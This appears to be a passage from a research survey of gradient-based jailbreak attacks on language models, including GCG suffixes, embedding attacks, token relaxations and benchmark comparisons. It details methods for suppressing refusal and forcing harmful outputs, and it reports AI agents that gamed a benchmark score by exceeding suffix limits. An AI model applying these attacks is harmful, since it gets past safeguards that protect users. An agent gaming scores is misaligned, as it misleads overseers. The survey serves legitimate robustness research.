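In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) optimised 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four models, 100 for every request in JailbreakBench, and studied which ones also worked on other requests. For each pair of suffix and request, they split the change in the model's state into a push against the refusal direction and a sideways shift. If the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a suffix moves the state from (3, 2) to (1, 5), the push is 2 and the sideways shift is 3. Of the suffix properties, the push best predicted success. The sideways shift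 mattered less, and its importance varied between models. Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one was a weak predictor.

Suppressing a single direction doesn't fully explain how suffixes work, though. On HarmBench, with the model's default system message, removing the direction from Llama-2-7B's weights had a success rate of 22.6%, while GCG reached 34.5%. If suffixes worked only by suppressing this direction, removing it should do at least as well. Without the system message, removing the direction succeeded 79.9% of the time, so that message keeps the model from answering many requests even when the direction is gone.

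*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also found more than one direction. It computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as those based on safety policy and those based on what the model can do. The directions differed, but adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and needlessly refuse more harmless ones. Removing a direction left other refusal components in place.

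### Suffixes optimised against the refusal direction

If the refusal direction is the cause, an attacker could aim at it directly and do without a target opening. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, kept GCG's search and replaced the token-forcing loss with

L(x) = (h·r)²,

where h is the model's internal state for the prompt x and r again has length 1. One version measured h at a single layer and token, and another averaged the loss over all of them. The researchers optimised shared suffixes on Llama-2-7B for 200 rounds and tested them on new requests.

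| Method | Replies with no refusal phrase | Replies the HarmBench judge called harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% |
| Direction suppressed at one layer and token | 84% | 4% |
| Direction suppressed at all layers and tokens | 91% | 1% |
| Direction removed inside the model | 98% | 62% |

The new loss does better in the first column. Cakar and colleagues infer from the 91% that refusal is spread across the model's layers and tokens. But word matching counted 39% of replies as successes even without an attack, and the second column shows almost no harmful answers from any suffix. Ordinary GCG also scored zero there, so 200 rounds may have been too few for either loss.

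The loss may be part of the problem. In the example above, moving the state from (3, 2) to (1, 5) lowers the loss from 9 to 1. The change in the second number doesn't affect the loss, even if that number represents the subject of the request, so a suffix can get a low loss by confusing the model. The usual target opening names the task, so optimizing for it somewhat favors suffixes that preserve the task. Removing the direction inside the model leaves the rest of the state unchanged at each step, which may be why it produced so many more real answers.

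### Why prefixes may work differently

The attention experiments by Ben-Tov and colleagues cover only suffixes. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the tokens of the target opening to each part of the prompt. Successful suffixes followed the familiar pattern of receiving more attention than the request in later layers. With successful prefixes, the request received more attention than the prefix in most layers, although the model still complied. The prefix's share was larger in the early layers, more so on some models than others.

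The two studies don't contradict each other, because Eddoubi and colleagues averaged attention weights from the reply's tokens, while Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the size of contributions at the last template marker. Even so, a successful attack evidently doesn't need to draw the reply's attention away from the request.

Token order may explain this. The request's tokens can attend to a prefix, so a prefix can change their internal states, and later tokens would then pick up the change when they attend to the request. A suffix can't change the request's internal states, so it has to compete with the request for attention at the template markers.

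Placing adversarial tokens before or after the request could affect whether the model still represents it as harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found one internal direction for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and a separate one for refusal at the template markers. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A suffix can't alter the states at the request's own tokens, so any sign of harm there must survive, but a prefix could weaken it. Comparing the harmfulness direction at those tokens with and without a successful prefix would test this. Eddoubi and colleagues recommend adding measurements of internal directions to the study of attention.

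## Attacks on continuous embeddings and the way back to words

The network works on embeddings, so an attacker who runs the model can bypass the embedding table and feed in any vectors instead of real tokens. This makes the search much easier, but the result isn't text that anyone could type. Several attacks therefore search among such vectors first, then convert what they find into tokens.

### Changing the vectors directly

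The basic embedding attack adds a vector δ to each token's embedding. *MIXAT* (2025), a paper on training models to resist attacks, writes the problem as

maximise log p(target | E(x) + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where E(x) stands for the embeddings of the prompt x, and ε limits the length of δ. The objective is the token-forcing loss with its sign reversed. The attacker follows the gradient in small steps and shortens δ whenever it exceeds the limit. Suppose "milk" has the embedding (0.2, 0.7) and ε is 0.1. If a step produces δ = (0.12, −0.16), which has a length of 0.2, the attacker halves it to (0.06, −0.08), and the model receives (0.26, 0.62).

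The limit keeps the vectors close to real tokens, which suits developers who train models on such attacks. An attacker who only wants an answer doesn't need it. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, set no limit. They leave the request's embeddings alone, because changing them could spoil the replies, and add up to 20 free vectors after the request. Each step changes every number in these vectors by the same amount α, in the direction that lowers the loss:

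e ← e − α × sign(gradient).

Each update moves every number in the embedding vectors by a fixed amount, α, in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. If the gradient is (3, −0.2) and α is 0.01, the first number falls by 0.01 and the second rises by 0.01. This rule was the most stable of the five tested. It changes every vector at every step, whereas GCG replaces one token per round.

### What embedding attacks achieve

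On AdvBench instructions, the attack needed nine steps on average to produce an affirmative reply. Schwinn and colleagues describe this as four orders of magnitude faster than attacks on tokens. That figure fits a comparison between the nine steps and the 256,000 candidates tested in a full GCG run, but GCG often succeeds well before a run ends.

With separate vectors for each request, the success rate was at least 99.4% on every model tested. This figure counts a request as broken if the reply at any step of the search passed a word-matching check. When only the reply at the first step that triggered the target opening was counted, the rate on Llama 2 was as low as 68.5%. When one set of vectors had to work on many requests, the vectors from the last step did worse than earlier ones, and on Vicuna the success rate fell from 87.1% to 71.2% as the number of vectors grew. The search can evidently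 overfit to the target opening.

An embedding attack can be used in far fewer settings than a token edit. Hosted services accept text, not vectors, so the attacker has to run the model themselves. The vectors are also tied to that model, because embeddings differ in length and meaning from one model to another. A token suffix, however, can be pasted into any chat window and sometimes works on models other than the one it was optimized on.

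The main alternative to an embedding attack is therefore further training, which also requires the weights. Schwinn and colleagues optimised one set of vectors on 130 requests and tested it on the rest of the data set, where it succeeded on 93.6% of requests after 90 steps. Further training on other data reached 88.8% after 50 steps and needed more memory.

Researchers can use the same method to find out what information a model retains. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The original model answered 34.5% of 55 questions about the books correctly, and the altered one answered 3.6%. The best attack raised this to 30.9%, counting a question as answered if any attempt was right. That figure includes answers decoded from the model's intermediate layers, and with the normal output alone the best attack reached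 25.5%. Sampling 100 ordinary replies per question reached 27.8% without an attack, so most of the forgotten material was available to anyone who asked often enough.

Every sequence of tokens is also a sequence of embedding vectors, so a model that no embedding vectors could defeat would also be safe from token edits. But as with the image attacks described earlier, a successful embedding attack doesn't show that any tokens would work.

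### Why the nearest token undoes the gain

The embeddings of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens are isolated points in a 4,096-dimensional space, and minimising the loss doesn't push vectors towards these points. Zou and colleagues found embedding attacks easy to construct, but noted that the optimised vectors typically don't match any tokens.

The obvious remedy is to replace each vector with the nearest token's embedding. A toy example with two dimensions shows how this can fail. Suppose the loss is

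L(x, y) = (x − 2)² + 10(y − 1)²,

and the search starts from "tea" at (0, 1). The gradient there is (−4, 0). With a step size of 0.25, x moves from 0 to 1, then to 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. The loss falls from 4 to 1, then to 0.25 and 0.06.

| Point | Embedding | Distance from the optimised vector | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tea" (start) | (0, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| Optimised vector | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 |
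| "milk" | (2, 2) | 1 | 10 |
| "jam" | (3.5, 1) | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The nearest token is "milk", which has a much higher loss than the token the search started from. "Jam" is further away but has a lower loss than "milk", because the loss rises slowly in the x direction and steeply in the y direction, a difference that distance doesn't measure. GCG would do better here, since the gradient at "tea" ranks "jam" first and an exact test would confirm the choice.

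Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, measured the loss of strength on real models. They ran Schwinn and colleagues' attack for 250 steps on 200 requests, then rounded each vector to the nearest token. The success rate was 6% on Llama 2 and between 19% and 30% on four other models. Some of these successes may not be due to the attack, because weakly trained models answer some harmful requests without one.

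### One embedding that keeps a model reasoning

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, examined the problem in an attack with a different aim. The attack tries to keep reasoning models from ever finishing the intermediate steps they write before answering. They optimised a single embedding, placed before a maths problem, to make words such as "Wait" and "But" more likely after the punctuation that ends a step.

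The embedding was optimised on 20 problems and tested on 50 from another data set. With it, R1-Llama, a reasoning model with eight billion parameters, reached the limit of 4,000 tokens every time. Without it, the model reached the limit on 2% of problems and wrote 921 tokens on average.

Replacing the embedding with the nearest token removed the effect and returned the loss to roughly its level before optimisation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the projection error, the distance from the optimised embedding to the nearest token, is larger than the attack can tolerate. The toy loss behaves the same way. Moving the optimised vector up by 0.1 raises the loss to only 0.1, but moving it by 1, to "milk", raises it to 10.

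To test this explanation, they trained two successful embeddings independently and measured the loss along the straight line between them. The loss stayed low near both ends, so each embedding still worked after small changes. When they rounded every point on the line to its nearest token, the loss was high everywhere.

They then tried to make the embedding more tolerant of rounding by adding random noise to it at every step. The optimisation still converged with noise ten times as large as the typical spread of the real embeddings' values, but rounding still destroyed the attack. One possible reason is that noise affects a longer vector less, so the optimisation may lengthen the embedding and move it even further from the real tokens. Rounding to the nearest token every 300 steps didn't work either. The loss jumped after each rounding, recovered, and jumped by about as much the next time.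 Other measures of distance gave no better results.

These failures show that the nearest token is a poor substitute, but another token might still work. With only one position to fill, an attacker could test each of R1-Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens directly, using about half as many tests as a full GCG run. This would show whether the attack fails because it rounds to the nearest token or because no token in the vocabulary works.

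### GBDA: a probability distribution over tokens

Other methods try to keep the search close to real tokens from the start. GBDA, one of the two attacks that failed on Vicuna in mid-2023, comes from Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. It gives every token at each position a score θ and turns the scores into probabilities. Real tokens drawn from these probabilities would block the gradient, so the search draws blends instead. The weight of token j in a blend is

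z_j = exp((θ_j + n_j)/T) / Σ exp((θ_v + n_v)/T),

where the n's are random noise, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and T is a temperature. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, and the gradient adjusts the scores. When T is low, one token dominates each blend. After the search, the attacker draws real tokens from the final probabilities.

A low temperature makes each blend nearly pure, but, as Geisler and colleagues point out, nothing makes the probabilities settle on one token. If "tea" and "jam" each have a probability of 50%, a low temperature produces blends that are almost all tea or almost all jam, but the final choice is equally likely to be either. GBDA also draws each position independently. Even if the best token had a probability of 0.9 at each of 20 positions, a draw would contain all 20 of the best tokens only 12% of the time. Guo and colleagues therefore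 draw repeatedly until a sample works.

This was enough to cut BERT's accuracy at classifying news items from 95.1% to 2.5%, while extra loss terms kept the text fluent and close to the original. Many different edits can make a classifier err, so a sample doesn't need one particular combination of tokens. Far fewer combinations work when the attack has to make a model produce a given text.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, identify another weakness in searches that compute weights from scores in this way. Leaving out the noise and setting T to 1, the derivative with respect to a token's score is

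∂L/∂θ_k = z_k(d_k − Σ z_j d_j),

where d_k is the derivative with respect to the token's weight. The factor z_k means that a token with a weight of 0.001 gets a signal 500 times weaker than an equally promising token with a weight of 0.5. Once the search has nearly discarded a token, it can hardly bring it back.

### PEZ: the gradient at the nearest real tokens

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) introduces PEZ, which stores a free vector for each position instead of blending tokens. At each step, PEZ finds the token nearest to each vector, computes the gradient at those tokens' embeddings, and applies it to the stored vectors. The model never runs on the stored vectors themselves. At the end, PEZ outputs the nearest tokens.

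In the toy example, PEZ gets past "tea" because it stores the unrounded vector between steps. A step from "tea" leads to (1, 1), which is still closest to "tea". A method that rounded the vector after each step would return to (0, 1) and repeat the same move forever. PEZ keeps (1, 1), applies the gradient at "tea" again and reaches (2, 1), where the nearest token is "milk". The gradient at "milk" is (0, 20), which moves the vector to (2, −4). The nearest token is now "jam", the best in the vocabulary.

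Small steps can add up until the token changes, and the gradient is computed at real tokens rather than at points between them. But PEZ then uses that gradient to move a different point, the continuous vector. In the toy example, the vector then alternates between "jam" and "tea", so the result depends on when the search stops. PEZ also tries only one token per position at each step, while GCG compares hundreds of replacements by their exact losses.

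PEZ did well on its intended task, finding a short prompt that makes an image generator reproduce a given picture. On one set of pictures, its eight-token prompts produced images with an average similarity of 0.697 to the originals, close to the 0.707 of a tool that used about 77 tokens and a large bank of phrases. Unrounded vectors scored only 0.408, even though the model used for the search and the image generator shared the same text encoder. This task is more forgiving than making a language model produce an exact text, because a slightly wrong prompt can still give a similar image.

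### Projected gradient descent on blended tokens

Geisler and colleagues also blend tokens, but they adjust the weights directly rather than through scores. Each position has one weight per token in the vocabulary. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, as they do in a one-hot vector. A step has four parts:

1. Move the weights against the gradient.
2. Restore the rule by subtracting the same amount from every weight and setting negative results to zero.
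3. If the weights are still too spread out, push them towards a single token.
4. Take the token with the largest weight at each position, measure the loss of this real prompt, and save it if it is the best so far.

Suppose the first part gives "tea", "milk" and "jam" the weights 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1. Subtracting 0.15 from each and setting the negative result to 0 gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which add up to 1. This removes many tokens from the blend, but a later gradient step can bring any of them back, because a token's gradient doesn't shrink with its weight.

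The third part uses the Gini index, 1 − Σp², where the p's are the weights. The index is zero when all the weight is on one token, and 0.375 for the weights above. With a limit of 0.18, the method would change those weights to 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The search tightens the limit gradually at first, then loosens and tightens it in cycles.

Even with these rules, a blend with a low loss can become a token with a higher one. In the example with "tea" at (0, 1) and "jam" at (3.5, 1), a blend of 3/7 tea and 4/7 jam gives the optimised vector (2, 1), with a loss of zero. Keeping the token with the larger weight selects "jam" and avoids "milk", but the loss rises to 2.25. In a later implementation, Geisler and colleagues also convert the chosen tokens to text and back before measuring the loss.

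After 60 seconds per request on Vicuna, the success rate by word matching was 87% for projected gradient descent, 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. The times for projected gradient descent are averages from runs on 25 requests in parallel. Its four-point lead over GCG is too small to mean much on 100 requests. Its lead over GBDA is large, and neither extra steps nor extra tuning explains it, because the two relaxations ran at nearly the same speed and GBDA had more tuning trials.

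Geisler and colleagues attribute most of this gain to how they represent the weights. The push towards single tokens lowered the average loss only from 0.085 to 0.078, with standard errors of about 0.01, so its contribution is uncertain. In one run on Falcon, the search narrowed about 65,000 tokens per position to around ten. Finding a better real prompt could still take many steps, because improving the blend often didn't improve the rounded version.

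*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) presents a newer relaxation that uses the loss to push each blend of tokens towards a single token. One added term controls how spread out the blend's weights are, and another penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the blend and the token with the most weight in it.

### ADC: fewer tokens in the blend as the target gets closer

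The method by Hu and colleagues, called ADC, also adjusts the weights directly, but it ties the size of the blend to progress on the target. At each step, it counts how many of the target's tokens the model still predicts wrongly and keeps only the

S = exp(number of wrong predictions)

heaviest tokens at each position, then rescales their weights to add up to 1. With 11 wrong predictions, S is about 60,000, more than Llama 2's whole vocabulary, so there is no restriction. With three, the method keeps about 20 tokens per position. With one, S is 2.7, so in a 20-token suffix it keeps three tokens at 14 positions and two at the other six. When every prediction is right, only one token remains at each position.

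The search can therefore move freely while it is far from the target, and it has little rounding left to do when it gets close. Hu and colleagues compared this rule with blends of a fixed size on AdvBench instructions:

| Tokens kept per position | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Always one | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always two | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always three | 98.5% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

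The result of zero for blends of three tokens on Llama 2 is consistent with the toy example, where a blend reaches a loss of zero that no single token can match. Always keeping a single token avoids this problem but restricts the search too early.

The method also depends on momentum, which adds earlier steps to the current one. Without momentum, the success rate on Llama 2 was 4.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the gradient at a single point is unreliable once most of the weights are zero.

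ADC slows down when the loss is already low, so the researchers tested a combined version. It uses half as many parallel searches and, if none succeeds, runs 100 rounds of GCG from the best suffix.

| Model | Test | GCG | ADC | ADC, then GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Instruction | 53.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Exact string | 41.3% | 32.6% | 75.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | Instruction | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
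| Vicuna-7B | Exact string | 90.6% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | Instruction | 98.1% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | Exact string | 52.4% | 92.9% | 98.4% |

ADC uses at most 93% as much computation as a full GCG run, and the combined version uses at most 67%. But ADC runs 16 searches of 5,000 steps each and checks a rounded suffix at every step. That gives it up to 80,000 chances per request to stop at a suffix that works, compared with 500 if GCG checks once per round. These extra chances may explain part of the advantage on instructions, but they can't explain the result for exact strings on Llama 2, where ADC alone did worse than GCG.

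### Regularised relaxation: a pull towards the average

Jacob Chacko and colleagues return to free vectors and add a penalty that keeps them from drifting away from the vocabulary:

loss = token-forcing loss + (λ/2) Σ‖e_i − ē‖².

Here e_i is the vector at position i, ē is the average of all the token embeddings, and λ sets the strength of the pull. In the models they examined, this average is close to zero, so they found it efficient to use weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks the vectors slightly at every step. When the search ends, they replace each vector with the nearest token.

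The penalty keeps the vectors in the region where the tokens are, but it doesn't pull them towards any particular token. In the toy example, the average embedding is (1.83, 1.33). Pulling the vector from (2, 1) towards this point still leaves "milk" as the nearest token, so the result is as bad as before.

It still helped on real models. Jacob Chacko and colleagues ran each attack for 250 steps on 200 requests and counted a success only when two judge models both classified the reply as harmful.

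| Model | GCG | Projected gradient descent | Free vectors, rounded | Regularised relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.5% | 8.5% | 6% | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 25.5% | 29.5% | 19% | 63% |
| Falcon-7B | 47.5% | 25% | 19.5% | 54.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.5% | 46% | 30% | 67% |
| MPT-7B | 43% | 24.5% | 20.5% | 52% |

The researchers report that the method was about two orders of magnitude faster than GCG. The comparison may understate the other attacks' performance, since 250 rounds is half of GCG's usual run and the researchers had to write their own version of projected gradient descent.

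The weight decay penalty helped much more on Vicuna than on Llama 2. On Vicuna, the success rate rose from 19.5% without it to 58.5% with a decay of 0.1, so the penalty accounts for nearly all the gain over rounded free vectors. On Llama 2, the rate rose only from 33% to 40.5%. Rounded free vectors reached 6% there, which suggests that the method's other changes mattered more on that model. These include adding a little noise to the starting vectors, capping the size of the gradient and adjusting the step size during the search.

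### Why the early relaxations found no exact matches

Zou and colleagues tested GBDA and PEZ alongside GCG in 2023, and neither produced any exact string from AdvBench. On Vicuna, their average losses were 2.9 and 2.3, compared with 0.1 for GCG. On instructions, GBDA succeeded 4% of the time and PEZ 11%. Both scored zero on Llama 2.

Part of the reason was that the 2023 comparison used an equal number of steps, which gave GCG far more computation. Each relaxation ran 16 searches of 500 steps, or 8,000 steps in total. With a forward and a backward pass per step, that is about 16,000 passes, or 6% of the 256,000 candidate tests in a GCG run. ADC also runs 16 searches, but each can take ten times as many steps.

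Budget can't fully explain the difference, because GBDA still reached only 40% when Geisler and colleagues gave it as much time as projected gradient descent. The two methods that adjust weights directly let discarded tokens return, while GBDA's scores make it hard for them to do so. These two methods also measure a real prompt at every step and can keep a good one even if the search later moves away from it. Zou and colleagues chose the best of the 16 GBDA or PEZ results only after the searches had finished.

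Forcing an exact string also leaves no room for rounding errors, while a model may still comply with an instruction if its response opens slightly differently. This probably explains why ADC did so well on instructions for Llama 2 but worse than GCG on exact strings. Finishing with 100 rounds of GCG raised the exact-match rate from 32.6% to 75.4%, even though the combined attack used less computation. The relaxation could get close to the target, but getting the last tokens right required exact tests of real token replacements.

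## Results at equal compute and on other models

Two of the studies described so far ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a separate suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests. Nguyen and colleagues judged success with a trained classifier and reported a rate of 4%, while Abad Rocamora and colleagues used word matching and reported 86%.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

The choice of judge can change how two sets of requests compare, as well as the overall measured success rate. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* describes GCG attacks on three open models. One set of requests came from AdvBench, and GPT-4o wrote the other, which asked for harmful scripts.

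| Model | Requests | Word matching | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Coding | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coding | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench | not given | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Coding | not given | 12.3% |

On the Llama model, attacks succeeded more often on the coding requests than on AdvBench, by 12 points when measured by word matching and 24 points with GPT-4o as judge. Word matching was useless on GPT-OSS-20B because that model writes out its reasoning first and rarely uses the usual refusal phrases in it.

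The paper concludes that larger models resist GCG better, but size may not be the cause, because the three models come from different developers and only the largest reasons before it answers. Each search also tested only 100 candidates in each of 200 rounds. These 20,000 tests are 8% of a full GCG run, which may be enough for a model with half a billion parameters but far too few for one with 20 billion. A longer search might well do better than 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B.

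The openings that Zhu and colleagues chose for each model showed that the target text can matter as much as the judge. Attacks also get different numbers of tries. ADC tries many rounded suffixes, for example, and BEAST gets five replies per request. Even attacks that run for the same number of rounds can use very different amounts of computation.

### The Claudini benchmark

*Claudini* removes most of these differences by running 33 published methods on the same task, with the same number of adversarial tokens and the same amount of computation. Each method has to make a model produce ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary, using 15 adversarial tokens and no accompanying request. The score is the token-forcing loss, so no judge is needed. Because the targets are random, no method can benefit from the meaning of the target text.

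Each attack gets 10^17 arithmetic operations. The benchmark estimates the cost of a forward pass as

operations = 2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens),

and a backward pass costs twice as much. For a model with seven billion parameters and 25 tokens of input and output, a forward pass takes 3.5 × 10^11 operations, so the budget pays for about 286,000 of them. That is slightly more than the 256,000 candidate tests in a full GCG run. A model with two billion parameters allows about a million passes for the same budget, which may be one reason why losses are usually lower on small models.

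The losses appear to be averages per target token. If so, at a loss of 4.43 the model typically gives each target token a probability of 1.2%, and at a loss of 1.85 it gives 16%. A model that spread its probability evenly over 128,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.8.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG with LSGM | 4.05 | 3.41 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
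| TAO | 5.16 | 3.84 | 1.51 | 3.26 |
| AttnGCG | 6.11 | 3.96 | 1.76 | 3.76 |
| MAC | 6.18 | 3.42 | 1.94 | 3.85 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 1.78 | 4.43 |
| Projected gradient descent | 7.12 | 3.54 | 1.88 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 0.27 | 4.47 |
| MAGIC | 8.12 | 5.39 | 2.17 | 5.18 |
| AutoPrompt | 11.67 | 7.55 | 6.47 | 9.24 |
| GBDA | 11.17 | 12.15 | 7.08 | 11.01 |
| PEZ | 11.98 | 10.86 | 3.66 | 11.21 |
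| Random search | 12.03 | 9.82 | 12.74 | 12.33 |

(The other two models are Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B.)

GCG keeps the large lead over AutoPrompt that it had in the 2023 comparisons when both get equal compute, so the lead doesn't depend on the settings that may have handicapped AutoPrompt. GBDA and PEZ had far less compute than GCG in 2023, but even with an equal amount they do little better on average than a uniform probability distribution would. The newer relaxations, projected gradient descent and ADC, match GCG on average, though ADC is by far the best of these methods on Gemma-2-2B and worse than GCG on Qwen and Llama 2.

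Some gains that developers reported for their own variants hold up better than others. LSGM, which halves part of the gradient in the backward pass, gives the best average of any earlier method. Its companion technique LILA scored 4.92 by itself, worse than plain GCG. *Claudini* calls these two techniques I-GCG. It lists the merging method that Jia and colleagues call I-GCG under another name, with a score of 3.88. MAGIC clearly beat GCG on Llama 2 in its developers' test, but in this comparison it did worse than GCG on four of the five models.

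### What the benchmark leaves out

Many of the 33 methods contain parts made for jailbreaking, and the benchmark removes most of them. It removes TAO's penalty for refusals, keeping only its way of choosing candidates, and the random search's handwritten template. In the REINFORCE version of GCG, it replaces the judge's score with the share of target tokens that the model got right. SlotGCG had no request to place its tokens in, so the researchers fixed half of its suffix as random filler, and it averaged about 11. The paper acknowledges that a low rank here doesn't mean a method is weak at its intended task.

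The four methods in the benchmark's gradient-free group averaged between 10.51 and 15.73, and BEAST, which also works without gradients, averaged 13.58. Gradient-free methods can outperform gradient-based ones when the aim is to get an answer to a request, so these averages are weaker evidence for gradients than they appear. RAILS, one of the four, averaged 13.01 in *Claudini*, but *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026), which introduced it, reports a success rate of 90.2% on Llama 2, compared with 43.9% for GCG. In an experiment with 250,000 evaluations, about as many as in a full GCG run, RAILS still succeeded 80% of the time.

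Forcing an affirmative opening is very different from forcing ten random tokens. The opening is ordinary text that the model may need little prompting to produce, so many suffixes may work. Random tokens are unlikely to follow any ordinary prompt, so the search has to control each one. An attack can therefore be good at jailbreaking even if it is poor at forcing random text. A method that excels at forcing text may still produce few real answers, as Zhu and colleagues found with GCG.

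*Claudini* includes one check on a different task. The attack had to make a model print a fixed word, even though the model's developers had trained it to ignore instructions hidden in documents. The methods that did best on random tokens also did best on this task. But printing a fixed word is token forcing too, so the check doesn't show that a lower loss leads to more harmful answers. The researchers also ran these attacks on token IDs without checking that each suffix stays the same when converted to text and back.

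### Tuning and methods written by AI agents

Published comparisons usually run GCG with its original settings. *Claudini* tuned 25 of the methods with a standard automatic search, using 100 trials per method on Qwen. Tuning alone took GCG from 4.43 to 3.26, almost level with the best untuned method.

Tuning a method on one model can also make it worse on others. Tuning lowered ADC's loss on Qwen from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on Llama 2 from 6.63 to 10.89, and ADC's average loss rose. The best tuned method had an average loss of 2.51.

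The researchers then had AI agents write new methods. An agent read the existing code and results, wrote a variant, tested it and repeated the process. The best two methods averaged 1.85. They came mostly from recombining published parts and adjusting settings, and the researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm. The agent did much better when it could build on the full library of existing methods. Its best loss on the development targets was 0.12 when it had all 33 methods, compared with 2.12 when it started with GCG alone. Agent-written methods also outperformed earlier ones against an open model that screens messages for safety.

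The improvement over GCG varied by model, and no method in the benchmark was best on every model. On Qwen, the two best methods had losses of 0.72 and 0.27, compared with 7.62 for GCG. On Llama 2, they had losses of 4.17 and 4.49, no better than GCG's 4.15 and worse than tuned GCG's 3.05.

In one run, an agent that had run out of real improvements began to game the score by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit, searching for lucky random starting points and starting new runs from the best suffix of earlier ones. None of this helped on new targets. Another agent found that a 15-token suffix has room for all ten target tokens, which makes it easy to get the model to repeat them. The researchers excluded these shortcuts, but similar differences in suffix length, starting point and number of restarts are common between published attacks and easy to miss.

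### GCG's transfer to closed models in 2023

All the results above come from attacks on models whose weights the attacker has. GCG's original paper claimed that its suffixes also worked on commercial models. Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco together, then tested them on 388 new requests.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
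|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With an instruction to begin "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Success with at least one suffix | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

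Later work tends to repeat the success rates in the paper's introduction, which are up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. Elsewhere, the paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, so its top figures are inconsistent. They also assume an attacker who tries up to four suffixes per request. A single short suffix worked on about a third of requests to GPT-4.

Attacks on PaLM-2 had even more chances to succeed, because Zou and colleagues generated eight replies each time and counted a success if any of them was harmful. If the replies were independent and all requests equally hard, the 36.1% success rate for one suffix would correspond to about 5% per reply.

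Joining the suffixes helped on GPT-3.5 but hurt on GPT-4, which more often failed to parse the long input and requested clarification. Claude's chat interface seemed to block some requests before they reached the model, but its API did not. Zou and colleagues suggest that results also differed between models because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Image attacks were already known to transfer well between a model and its copies.

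### Meade and colleagues on open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim of transfer on 13 open models. They optimised three suffixes for each of the combinations of source models that Zou and colleagues had used, then measured

gain = success rate with the suffix − success rate without it,

counting negative values as zero. Subtracting the rate without the suffix matters for models such as Koala-7B, which gave harmful replies to 32% of the plain AdvBench requests in one test. The judge was Llama Guard, a model trained to detect harmful text.

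Transfer was inconsistent. The suffixes from Vicuna partly worked on Guanaco-7B, and those from two of the three combinations worked on MPT-7B. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average gain was zero. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 with word matching, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put less weight on the results from these closed models because a developer may have blocked known suffixes or added filters without telling anyone.

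The three models with no gain belong to families whose safety training used preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between replies and includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. Most of the others had learned to refuse only by imitating example replies. To study this difference, Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 to imitate Llama-2-7B-Chat. The copy gave harmful replies to an average of only 0.2% of plain requests across five test sets, but GCG broke it faster and more often than it broke Llama-2-7B-Chat.

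The two models had the same chat template and system message, so those don't explain the difference. But the original model had also had other safety training, so the experiment doesn't prove that preference optimisation made it more robust. OpenChat-3.5, which had no such safety training, also resisted the transferred suffixes.

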